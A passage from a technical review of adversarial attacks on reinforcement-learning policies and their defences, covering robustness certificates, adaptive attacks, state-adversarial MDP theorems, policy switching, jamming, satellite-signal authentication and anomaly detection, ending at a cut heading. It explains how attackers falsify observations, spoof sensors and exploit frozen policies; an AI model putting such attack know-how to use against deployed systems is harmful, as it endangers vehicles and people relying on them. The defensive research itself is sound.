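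A one-cell error is very large on a grid this small, and the defence did much better elsewhere. On a continuous version of the grid with a smaller budget, the pessimistic policy earned 3.7 without an attack and an ordinary policy earned 4.1. Under an attack designed for each policy's way of choosing actions, the pessimistic policy earned 2.0 and the ordinary one −20.8. In Cart Pole, with a budget of 0.05, Venkatesh and colleagues added the pessimistic choice to an ordinary network without retraining it. The modified network kept the maximum score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful errors, which cut the unmodified network's score to about 300. Each Cart Pole decision took about 34 times as long, but still only about a thousandth of a second. A team could therefore try this on a policy it isn't allowed to retrain, provided it has the policy's value estimates and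 a reliable model of how the system moves.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no observation in B(s) can have a stated effect. Convex relaxation provides one for DQN policies. If its upper limits show that no other action's estimated return can exceed the preferred action's anywhere in B(s), no attacker within the budget can change the action at that step.

Zhang and colleagues computed the share of certified actions for four Atari games at a budget of 1/255. It was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In a fully certified episode, the attacker can't change any action, so the score is fixed too, but only for the starting conditions tested. If n steps lack a certificate and the attacker can choose between two actions at each, the episode can unfold in up to 2ⁿ ways, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 such steps. For policies with continuous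 actions, such as a steering angle, the method only bounds how far the attacker can shift the action. Bounding the return requires knowing how the environment responds.

The share of certified actions can understate or overstate a policy's safety. If an attacker can change the braking vehicle's readings by 3 m, its action is certified at about 95% of the readings on an approach from 100 m. The exceptions are the readings at 18, 17, 16 and 15 m, where the policy switches to braking. Yet the vehicle is safe under this threat model because it still stops 2 m short of the obstacle. A vehicle that never brakes would have every action certified but would hit every obstacle.

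A certificate also covers only the trained parameters it was computed for. Zhang and colleagues' Freeway policy was certified to keep its score of 30 in the tested episodes under any attack of up to 1/255. When Sun and Zheng trained and tested another policy using the same method, the PA-AD attack reduced its score from 30 to 20 at the same attack size.

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without any analysis of the network's interior. The system makes many copies of an observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If that action wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no change to the observation smaller than

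σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At a reading of 25 m with σ = 5 m, 97.7% of the noisy readings are above the vehicle's 15 m threshold. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, so the certificate covers errors up to 10 m, which is exactly the distance to the threshold.

Certifying even small changes to images takes a lot of noise and computation. The formula measures a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 28,224 values of an Atari observation by 1/255 gives a length of 168/255, or 0.66. Suppose the system draws 1,000 noisy copies and the policy chooses the same action for every one. Then p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a length of 2.46σ. Covering a length of 0.66 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.27, more than a quarter of the brightness range. The policy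 would have to play well from extremely grainy images and run 1,000 times for each decision.

Both kinds of certificate hold only within the assumed budget. Sun and Zheng found that Pong policies trained for a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, coped with 3/255 but lost almost every point at 15/255. Other changes exceed the budget even though they may look harmless. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white. According to Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, earlier experiments found that certified policies were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to barely visible but natural changes of this general kind. A certificate for tiny pixel changes may therefore not help an owner who expects dirt on the lens or a poster by the road, and could even leave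 them worse off.

### Testing a hardened policy

A hardened policy can pass a test and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Under random noise, Fan and colleagues' three adversarially trained policies for CarCircle had safety costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the ordinary policy. The attack from recordings raised their safety costs to between 65 and 72.

A fair test of a defence needs at least an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Venkatesh and colleagues first tested their pessimistic grid policies against attackers that had access to the true position but not to the set of positions the policy still treated as possible. The average return was −159, and it fell to −435 against new attackers trained with access to that set. Sun and Zheng had left such an attacker as an open problem in 2024, so the earlier results for this defence probably overstate its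 strength.

Even an undefended policy can pass a standard test. On the continuous grid, a ten-step projected gradient attack left the ordinary policy's return almost unchanged at 4.1, but the attack designed for the way that policy chooses actions reduced it to −20.8. The gradient attack changed the action in 28% of the states, while a simple check of points within the budget found inputs that changed it in 47%.

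Trained attackers can fail too. In Cart Pole, the attacker that learned from the ordinary reward never ended an episode during its training against four of the five pessimistic policies. The pole stays up for so long that the attacker gets no feedback on which false readings bring the pole closer to falling. Venkatesh and colleagues did not count the resulting perfect scores as evidence of robustness, and trained another attacker that was rewarded for any tilt of the pole. Against this second attacker, the pessimistic policies averaged 420 and the ordinary ones 300, but one pessimistic policy scored only 100 where its ordinary counterpart scored 335.

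## Why a fixed policy alone cannot remove the attack surface

Hardening limits the harm that small false observations can do, but a sensor remains part of the attack surface as long as the policy responds to it. How much control an attacker gains through that sensor depends mainly on which false observations they can present.

### Every action on demand

Suppose the attacker can present any observation in any state. Let π be a deterministic policy, and let A(π) be the set of actions that it takes for at least one observation:

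A(π) = {π(o) : o is a possible observation}

For every action a in the set A(π), some observation o makes the policy take a. An attacker can present such an observation at every step, and so can make the system carry out any sequence of actions from A(π), whatever the true state is. If the policy is stochastic, the attacker can choose among its action distributions at each step but can't fix which action is drawn.

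A policy with memory can discount a reading that doesn't fit the earlier ones, but an attacker can still steer it by presenting a consistent false episode from the start, such as the output of a simulator that responds to the policy's actions. The policy then acts as it would if the episode were real.

The braking vehicle illustrates the argument for any threshold T. Suppose its sensor can report distances from 0 to 100 m. If the attacker always presents a reading above T, the vehicle never brakes and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the attacker presents a reading of T or less on an empty road, the vehicle stops unnecessarily. Moving T within the sensor's range leaves both attacks in place. With a threshold of 100 m or more, the vehicle brakes at every reading and cannot travel. With a threshold below zero, it never brakes and hits every obstacle even without an attack. The same holds for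 a network with a million parameters, because the argument doesn't depend on how the policy computes its actions.

The attacker can trigger only actions that the policy can take. If the developers cap the vehicle's speed at 5 m/s, no false reading can cause an impact at 10 m/s. The argument also depends on the attacker controlling every informative input. A policy can still respond correctly to a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

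Only a policy with the same output for every observation leaves the attacker no choice. Such a policy is useless for most tasks, but Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, found an exception in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. With the game's default start and a horizon of 12 decisions, the best play was a set sequence of moves that did not depend on the screen, so false images could not affect it. An attacker had no influence until the researchers made the start uncertain. Engineers rarely need a learned policy for a task that always unfolds the same way.

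### What remains true when falsification is limited

An attacker limited to a perturbation set B(s) can trigger only the actions that the policy takes on observations in B(s). Even that influence may be harmless, as it is for the braking vehicle with errors of up to 5 m. The argument about an unlimited attacker therefore doesn't prove that a fixed policy must fail against a limited attacker.

A policy without memory cannot always act correctly if an attacker can make two states that need different actions look the same. Suppose an observation o belongs to both B(s) and B(s′), the sets of observations the attacker can present in states s and s′. When the policy sees o, it must choose actions with the same probabilities in both states. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, a policy that chooses the right action for s with probability p earns an average of p in s and 1 − p in s′.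 A deterministic policy therefore earns nothing in one of the two states, while a policy that chooses each action with equal probability averages 0.5 in both. No policy that relies on o alone can guarantee an average above 0.5 in both.

The pessimistic rule resolves this conflict for the braking vehicle by assuming the shortest possible distance. With a budget of 7 m, a reading of 17 m could mean the obstacle is anywhere from 10 m to 24 m away, so the vehicle brakes as if it were at 10 m. If the obstacle is really at 24 m, the vehicle only stops early. But if a lorry is following closely, braking hard at 24 m could cause another collision, and then no response to the reading is safe at both distances.

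### Three states and two theorems

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the state-adversarial MDP contains a small example of this conflict. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. One action stays in the current state, and the other moves to the next, with S3 leading back to S1. The reward is 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The attacker can show the policy any of the three states at any time.

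| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3; no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The ordinary best policy loses its entire return under attack, because the attacker makes every action wrong by presenting S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. The last three policies ignore their observations, so an attack doesn't change their returns. Of the eight possible deterministic policies without memory, six stay for some observations and move on for others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and keep their returns at 0. The other two are in the last two rows of the table.

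Theorem 3 states that some state-adversarial MDPs have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. The table proves this, since the coin-tossing policy guarantees 50 in every state, while each deterministic policy falls below 50 in at least one. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any stochastic one. A policy that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it observes, does better than the fair coin, guaranteeing about 61 from S1, 66 from S2 and 63 from S3.

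A policy that is best in every state under the strongest attack doesn't always exist, even among stochastic policies (Theorem 4). In the example, such a policy would have to guarantee 100 from S2, because a policy that always stays guarantees that much. It would have to stay after every observation, since the attacker could exploit any observation that might make it move on. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S1, where the coin earns 50.

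Both theorems prove that such tasks exist, not that they are common. Theorem 4 rules out a single policy that is best from every state. It does not rule out a policy with a good guarantee, or one that is best for a known starting state. The example gives the attacker unlimited choice, so it is not evidence of a problem at small attack budgets. Both theorems cover only policies without memory.

Memory helps a lot if the starting state is known. From S1, a policy that moves on once and then stays for ever earns 100 against any attacker. The same policy earns 99 from S2 but 0 from S3, where the single move leads to S1. Each starting state has a policy that guarantees 100, but the policy must begin by moving on if the state is S1 and by staying if it is S2. The attacker can present the same observation in both cases, so no policy can begin correctly in both. Kaplowitz and colleagues use this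 example to extend the negative result to policies with memory, a case the 2020 paper left open.

They also prove that, for a given probability of each starting state, a policy with the best possible guarantee does exist. It forms one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In their Freeway test, the game began in one of two states whose images the attacker could make indistinguishable. The best policy without memory was worth 0.759 against an attacker without memory. When both sides had memory, the value rose to 0.817, close to the 0.857 for play without an attacker. But in a two-step game they constructed, giving both sides memory lowered the value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could remember the policy's first action.

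### How freezing helps the attacker

When an attacker and a policy learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The attacker can practise against a copy of the policy and expect any attack that succeeds there to keep working. The same attack should also work on every other copy of the product until its owner replaces the policy.

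*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. The attacker may change any combination of states, observations, actions and rewards. The result also holds when the attacker wants to steer the policy's actions towards those of a chosen target policy.

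The defender needs a policy that performs well against the attacker's best response. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding such a policy is NP-hard, even approximately, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. If the attacker cannot falsify observations, the defender can in many cases efficiently compute an optimal memoryless policy. These results describe how computation grows in the worst case, so a particular task may still be easy to defend. Tasks with image inputs have so many states that computing an exact attack would take far too long, even with a polynomial-time algorithm.

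Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an approximate attack on a frozen policy can require little training. They took published policies for two-player games between simulated robots, each trained against old versions of its opponent for 680 to 1,360 million steps. They froze these victims and trained new opponents against them for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 3% of the victims' training. The new opponents saw the victims' actions but not their parameters, and earned a reward only for winning.

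In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while a new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner failed because of what it observed by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a constant value. This masked runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker, compared with 47% for the unmasked runner. Ignoring the blocker removed almost all of the attack's effect but made the runner much worse at the normal game.

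The runner received the blocker's true position, so the attacker here didn't falsify anything. The attack was also less successful in other games. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, the adversary beat one victim by kneeling in the middle of the ring but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. Its win rate was much lower still in contests between four-legged robots, perhaps because the attacker could manipulate only 15 position values instead of 24.

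Retraining the victim runner against the adversary and freezing it again gave only temporary protection. The retrained runner lost only about 10% of games to that adversary, down from 87%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, the new one won at least as often as the first had. It won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so the retraining may have fixed the original weakness. Retraining also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained on a mixture of opponents lost 57% of games to that blocker, up from 48%, and one retrained only on the adversary lost its ability to play against it.

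### Fixed policies that withstand attack

A fixed policy isn't necessarily exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third can publish this rule and still lose nothing on average, because the opponent can't predict the next move. Similarly, even an attacker who knows an equilibrium policy completely can't push its expected return below the guaranteed value. But that value may be low. In the three-state example, no policy without memory can guarantee as much from S1 as an ordinary policy earns there without an attack.

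Equilibrium policies also take a long time to compute. On random games with four actions per decision, the method of Kaplowitz and colleagues took an average of 52 seconds for a horizon of eight steps and about 37 minutes for ten. Adding two steps multiplies the time by 20 to 30. Their Freeway game took only two seconds for 12 steps because many of its situations were equivalent. A robot that acts ten times a second for a minute makes 600 decisions, far beyond these horizons.

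*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger practical evidence for fixed policies. The study tested a learned policy for a security centre, a system that the US Army Research Lab had helped to develop. About 1,919 alerts arrive every hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920, so small disturbances create a backlog. The policy observes the backlog, the time left in a two-week period and its remaining reserve of 28,800 extra inspections, and decides when to call in more analysts. A wait of more than four hours counts as unacceptable.

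Shah and colleagues fixed the policy and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that sends extra alerts. The attacker had access to the backlog and the remaining reserve. The table shows the results over 500 simulated runs per test. The daily cap spreads the attacker's alerts evenly over the 14 days.

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| As many extra alerts as the reserve, daily cap | Wait never above 2 hours |
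| As many extra alerts as the reserve, no cap | Wait never above 3 hours |
| 10% more alerts than the reserve, daily cap | Above 4 hours in 22% of all hours |
| Alerts in batches of 30 instead of 60, daily cap | Above 4 hours in 12% of all hours |

The researchers were surprised that the policy resisted the first two attackers, because it had trained only against random disturbances. They then proved that some defending policy has the best possible guarantee against every attacker, and that the strength of this guarantee depends on how many alerts the attacker has and how many extra inspections the defender has. If the attacker has no more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, the defender can keep the backlog within bounds with high probability by making x extra inspections whenever the backlog exceeds a set limit by x. If the attacker's alerts outnumber the extra inspections by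 more than 4,800, every policy almost certainly fails.

The attack with smaller batches exploited the original model's assumption that attackers send alerts in multiples of 60. An extra analyst has to work for at least 15 minutes, which is enough for 60 inspections, so sending 30 alerts at a time provoked responses out of proportion to the number of alerts. The attacker used up the reserve this way and then let the backlog grow. After Shah and colleagues retrained the policy on this attack, the wait stayed within two hours 95% of the time. They found no further harmful attack, even when the attacker could send alerts one at a time.

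This attacker sent real alerts, and the policy always received the true backlog. Each extra alert used up part of the attacker's limited budget, and the defender could cancel it with one inspection. Falsifying the backlog figure would need no such budget. If an intruder could make the backlog appear to be zero, the policy would presumably call nobody, however large its reserve was. The study therefore shows that a fixed policy can cope with a hostile environment of limited strength, but it doesn't test false observations.

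### Drawing the threshold at random

The success of random choices in games suggests a simple defence for the braking vehicle. For each drive, it could draw a new braking threshold uniformly at random between 12 m and 18 m, instead of always braking at 15 m. The policy is still fixed, because its parameters don't change.

Suppose the attacker adds b metres to every reading. With a threshold T, the vehicle begins to brake at a true distance of T − b, and it needs 10 m to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle whenever T is below 10 + b. For b between 2 m and 8 m, the probability of this is

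(b − 2)/6

| Added distance | Always 15 m | Random, 12–18 m | Always 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 m | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 m | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 7 m | 1 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 8 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a budget of 7 m, the random threshold lowers the chance of a collision from 1 to 5/6, but an attacker who can try twice causes at least one collision with probability 35/36. From 8 m upwards, the random threshold doesn't help. Below 5 m it makes collisions more likely, because it sometimes picks a threshold that is too low. Always braking at 18 m is safer than the random rule at every budget between 2 m and 8 m, although the vehicle then stops 8 m short of every obstacle. Drawing a new threshold for every reading leaves the chance of a collision at 5/6 for a budget of 7 m.

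Randomness helps in rock-paper-scissors and the three-state example because the attacker can't choose a harmful move without predicting what the other side will do. Against the braking vehicle, adding as much distance as possible is the best attack for every threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the vehicle has drawn.

### Switching among several policies

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, a more ambitious defence that keeps several policies and learns during operation which one works best. A policy hardened against the strongest attack usually performs poorly when the attack is weak or absent, and PROTECTED is designed to avoid this.

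PROTECTED has a training stage and an adaptation stage. In training, it builds a small set of policies one at a time. It trains each new policy together with an attacker, choosing the pair so that the new policy outperforms the best existing one against that attacker by as much as possible. The set therefore gains policies that are good against different attackers, rather than several versions of the same worst-case defence.

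After deployment, the parameters of every policy stay fixed and only the probability of choosing each one changes. At the start of an episode, the system draws a policy π with probability ω(π) and records the total reward R. It then credits that policy with R/ω(π) and the others with 0. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that the system rarely tries some policies. The new probabilities are proportional to

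exp(η × total credit so far)

where η sets the speed of adaptation. This is a standard method for repeated choices where only the chosen option reveals its reward.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the return that the system earned and the return that the best single policy would have earned against the same attackers. Suppose the set has K policies, each episode has H steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. After T episodes, the expected regret per episode is at most

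2H√(K ln K / T) + gap

The gap is the largest margin by which a policy outside the set could outperform the best one inside it against some attacker. With five policies, the first term falls to 20% of the maximum return after about 800 episodes and to 10% after about 3,200, even if the attacker changes tactics between episodes.

Low regret doesn't mean safety. If the attacker can present any distance, the vehicle crashes whatever braking threshold it uses, and the regret is zero because no policy in the set would have done better. A limited attacker can also exploit the fact that regret averages rewards over all drives. Suppose the vehicle can use a threshold of 12 m, which earns 1 for a safe drive, or 18 m, which earns 0.9 because it stops earlier than necessary. A collision earns 0. After 900 drives without an attack and 100 drives with 7 m added to each reading, the 12 m policy has earned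 900 and crashed 100 times. The 18 m policy would also have earned 900 without crashing, so a system that used 12 m throughout would have no regret. A larger penalty for collisions would make the 18 m policy score higher, but it would also widen the range of rewards, which weakens the guarantee in proportion.

Liu and colleagues also prove two limits on what adaptation can achieve. First, if the system has to compete with every possible policy instead of a small set, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero at a practical rate. This holds even if the attacker has only one false observation available in each state. The proof lets the attacker swap states that behave very differently, so it may not apply to small errors in a system that responds smoothly. Second, a small set of policies can be inadequate. In one task with two states, two actions and episodes of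 H steps, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies has a gap of at least 0.25. For an episode of 20 steps, getting below that gap would take over a million policies.

Neither limit was a problem in the experiments. The table compares PROTECTED, which uses five policies, with WocaR-PPO, a single policy trained by the pessimistic method from the previous section. Each figure is the average reward over 50 episodes.

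| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR-PPO under PA-AD | PROTECTED under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Under PA-AD, the improvement was large for Walker and Ant but small for Hopper and HalfCheetah compared with the variation between episodes. Without an attack, Walker and HalfCheetah improved clearly, but Hopper and Ant hardly did. Under the SA-RL attack, PROTECTED did slightly worse than WocaR-PPO on HalfCheetah. Switching can't explain all of the Walker result. Ordinary Walker policies earned about 4,500 without an attack in the earlier studies, so PROTECTED's 6,319 suggests that its training also produced a better way of walking. Three policies were enough to beat the competing methods on all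 four robots, and training took about twice as long.

PROTECTED found the best policy in its set within 800 episodes. That is quick for a simulated robot, which can fall over without damage, but a real vehicle can't learn from hundreds of collisions. PROTECTED also did better than single policies against attackers who switched on and off, periodically or at random. These attackers didn't time their attacks to the policy currently in use, as a real attacker might.

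Adaptation also relies on feedback that the attacker can't falsify. If the reward comes from the same sensor as the observations, an attacker can make the wrong policy look successful and influence which policy the system uses. A switching defence could then add to the attack surface instead of reducing it.

### Staying ahead of a learning jammer

Switching is more likely to work against an attacker who must predict the next action. In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) simulated a radio that at each step chose one of 16 channels, only two of which were good. The radio's policy had learned the regular pattern in which the good channels changed. It chose a good channel about 95% of the time, or a little over 85% if it tried a random channel one time in ten. The attacker was a second learned policy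 that observed the radio's behaviour and blocked one channel at each step.

The attack reduced the radio's accuracy to 14% on average, barely above the 12.5% expected from choosing at random, even though the radio kept learning throughout. The attacker stopped whenever the radio began to form a new policy and resumed once it had returned to its old one. A policy that continues to learn is therefore not automatically safer than a frozen one.

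One defence that Wang and colleagues tested uses two "orthogonal" policies, which rarely make the same transitions between channels. Training pushes each policy away from the transitions the other uses most. They also have to share as many channels as possible, because the attacker could otherwise learn both patterns at once. Every 2,000 steps, the radio checks its accuracy and switches policies if accuracy has fallen below a limit such as 40%. This raised the average accuracy under attack from 14% to about 52%. Without an attack, the two policies reached 80.5% and 71.5%, so the radio should use its original policy until an attack begins.

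Another defence chose channels more randomly and adjusted the probabilities based on recent success. It reached 39% when the radio could detect whether a blocked channel would otherwise have been good, and about 30% when it could not.

In the most successful defence, the radio trained a model to predict which channel the jammer would choose, and the model matched the real jammer 82% of the time. When the model chose the channel that the radio was about to use, the radio usually picked another at random. Its accuracy recovered to about 90%. This defence assumes that the attacker learns in a known way and that the radio has the same information as the attacker. An attacker who recognised the defence could presumably train against it, but the study doesn't include such a test.

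The orthogonal policies also helped distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the environment. Under attack, the radio's accuracy with these policies fluctuated around 55%, but it fell almost to zero when the pattern of good channels changed. The radio could therefore try the orthogonal policies first, then switch to the imitation defence if the result pointed to an attack, or retrain if it pointed to a change in the environment.

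These results don't carry over directly to false observations. The jammer blocked channels rather than altering readings, and it failed whenever it chose a different channel from the radio. An attacker who can make the road look clear to the braking vehicle doesn't need to make a similar guess.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Network security researchers have explored unpredictable responses for a similar reason. Happa, Bashford-Rogers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deception in Network Defences using Unpredictability* that most network defences react to a given action the same way every time, so attackers can plan around the reaction. Their system chooses at random from responses that analysts have approved in advance. They found it promising in laboratory tests but did not try it on a working network. The approval step would suit a physical system too, since a random action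 is acceptable only if every option is safe.

Attackers can also adapt to defences that respond to them. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues studied this with image classifiers in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). Their attacker submits images, sees only the resulting labels, and gradually finds smaller changes that still produce a wrong label. An active defence looks for signs of this, such as a series of similar images, and then rejects the queries or returns misleading answers.

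Many earlier tests used attackers with fixed settings, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust the attack while it was running. The attacker learned how far to move at each step and how to disguise related images, for instance by rotating or shifting them. It evaded an established detector without receiving any signal when the detector rejected an image. The researchers conclude that active defences are a "necessary" but "insufficient" complement to hardening the model, and that these defences also need to adapt.

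The adaptive attacks succeeded, which is direct evidence that active defences are insufficient. The claim that they are necessary applies only to attackers who need many queries to the deployed system, where each answer gives the defender a chance to intervene. Like query limits, these defences do nothing against an attacker who practises on a purchased copy or erases an obstacle from the sensor data.

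A fair test of a system that switches between policies should include an attacker who knows all the policies, observes which one is in use and chooses when to act. Liu and colleagues partly do this by describing an attacker who looks for one strategy that does well against every mixture of their policies. This attacker prepares for the system's best reply but doesn't react to the system's changes during operation. A stronger attacker could wait until the system settled on its least cautious policy, attack for a few episodes, and stop before the probabilities of choosing each policy shifted.

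## Checking observations and protecting the sensor channel

Neither training the policy nor switching between policies enables the braking vehicle to recognise a plausible false reading. The remaining defences work outside the policy, either by making it harder to put false data into the sensor channel or by comparing the data with something the attacker doesn't control.

### Authenticating the source

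Suppose the vehicle's sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each reading, computed from the reading and a secret key. The braking computer holds the same key and rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. If an intruder on the cable between them changes a reading from 15 m to 20 m, the computer will reject it. The intruder could still record a valid reading of 20 m and resend it later, so the code must also cover a counter or a time stamp.

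Authentication codes don't stop a laser aimed at the sensor, because the sensor measures the false echo and attaches a valid code to the result. Authentication has to begin at the point where an attacker could inject a false signal, which for a LiDAR is the light pulse. Some recent sensors use pulse fingerprinting, which partly solves the problem.

Satellite navigation has the same problem at two points, because a receiver works out its position from both the message each satellite broadcasts and the time the signal takes to arrive. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has authenticated the message since July 2025 through a service called OSNMA. It adds a digital signature to the open signal, which receivers check with a public key. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have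 needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. The service allows a receiver to identify data that lacks a valid signature, but it doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee a correct position. The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes meaconing, in which an attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby. The messages keep their signatures, but the signals arrive late, so the receiver computes the wrong place or time.

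A further Galileo service will therefore encrypt the ranging signal, which the receiver uses to measure travel time. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast this signal for two hours. Receivers in the Netherlands and Norway used it to find their position, and the Norwegian test took place at an event where the authorities deliberately jam and spoof signals. ESA expects the two services together to defeat "a wide range of spoofing attacks", and validation is due in 2027 (*Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, 2026). An attacker can't generate the encrypted signal but can rebroadcast it along with the rest, so the receiver still has to detect the resulting delay, for instance with its own accurate clock.

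A failed authentication check doesn't prove that a signal was forged. Researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that they found authentication failed for some satellites, even though no signals were spoofed and the receiver never completely lost track of the real ones. A system that treats every failure as an attack will raise false alarms whenever reception is poor. If it ignores failures, an attacker can jam the signal first and then spoof it.

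### Independent sensors and physical limits

The braking vehicle can also use its wheels to measure how far it has moved. If it moves 1 m between readings, the measured distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 1 m. Suppose the vehicle rejects any reading whose change differs from the wheel measurement by more than 0.2 m. The attacker can then add up to 0.2 m of false distance per reading, so an offset of 7 m takes 7/0.2 = 35 readings. The vehicle travels 35 m in that time, so the attacker has to start when the obstacle is about 50 m away to have the full offset in place at 15 m. Without the check, the attack could start at 15 m.

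The attacker can start a little later by letting the offset keep growing during the last 15 m. An impact at 4.5 m/s only requires the reading to still be above 15 m when the true distance is 9 m. An offset of 6.2 m is enough, so the first false reading can come at 39 m. With the check, the attack still takes 31 false readings instead of seven, so the check makes the attack longer and easier to notice but does not prevent it.

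Comparing totals works better than comparing single steps. Suppose the vehicle stores a reading from 60 m out, measures how far its wheels have travelled since then, and allows an error of 1 m in the total. However slowly the attacker builds up an offset, it can never exceed 1 m, which is too little to cause a collision. This works only if the reading at 60 m was true.

Both checks assume that the obstacle stands still. If the obstacle is a moving car, the distance to it can shrink slowly or even grow without any attack. A check that allows for this will also accept false readings that imitate a car pulling away.

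A radar that measures the same distance would help with moving obstacles, but the designer has to decide what the vehicle does when the two sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reads 15 m or less, an attacker has to falsify both to cause a collision but only one to cause a needless stop. If it brakes only when both do, the reverse is true. With three sensors, the vehicle can use the middle reading, and an attacker who controls one sensor can't push the result outside the range of the other two.

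Extra sensors help only if the attacker must do extra work to fool each one. Two LiDARs of the same model may both fail under the same laser. Two different types of sensor are safer, but an attacker may still be able to falsify both, as in *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

### Detecting and repairing suspect observations

Simple physical rules are hard to write for a camera image or for the 111 values that describe a simulated four-legged robot, but a network can learn what normal observations look like. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, added two such networks to trained policies without changing the policies' parameters.

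The detector encodes the sequence of observations so far and tries to reproduce it from the code. It trains only on normal sequences, so it reproduces unusual ones badly. The system treats the latest observation o as falsified if any of its values differs from the reproduction o′ by more than a threshold C:

max |o − o′| > C

The denoiser then estimates the true observation, and the policy receives this estimate instead. Xiong and colleagues generated the denoiser's training data by running attacks on recorded observations, so they did not have to make a robot fall to collect it.

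The table shows average rewards for PPO policies. "Worst" means the lowest reward under any of four attacks. The last column is for policies trained against a learned attacker using Zhang and colleagues' alternating method.

| Robot | Defended, no attack | Undefended, worst | Defended, worst | Trained against attacker, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Walker | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
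| HalfCheetah | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Ant | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

With the defence in place and no attack, the robots kept 91% to 100% of their reward across these policies and five others trained with a different algorithm. Under the worst attack, however, the PPO policies trained against an attacker did better than the defence on four of the five robots.

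The attackers in the table didn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who computed their changes against both the denoiser and the policy and tried to keep the detector's error small. The largest further loss of reward was 28%, for an Ant policy. But in 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the reward went up, once by 63%.

An attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler attack, so extra knowledge can't make the attacker weaker. The increases mean the search for a better attack failed in those cases. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the random numbers in both networks and the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. A more careful attacker could average over many random draws, so the true worst case may well be higher than 28%.

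### Attacks that imitate normal observations

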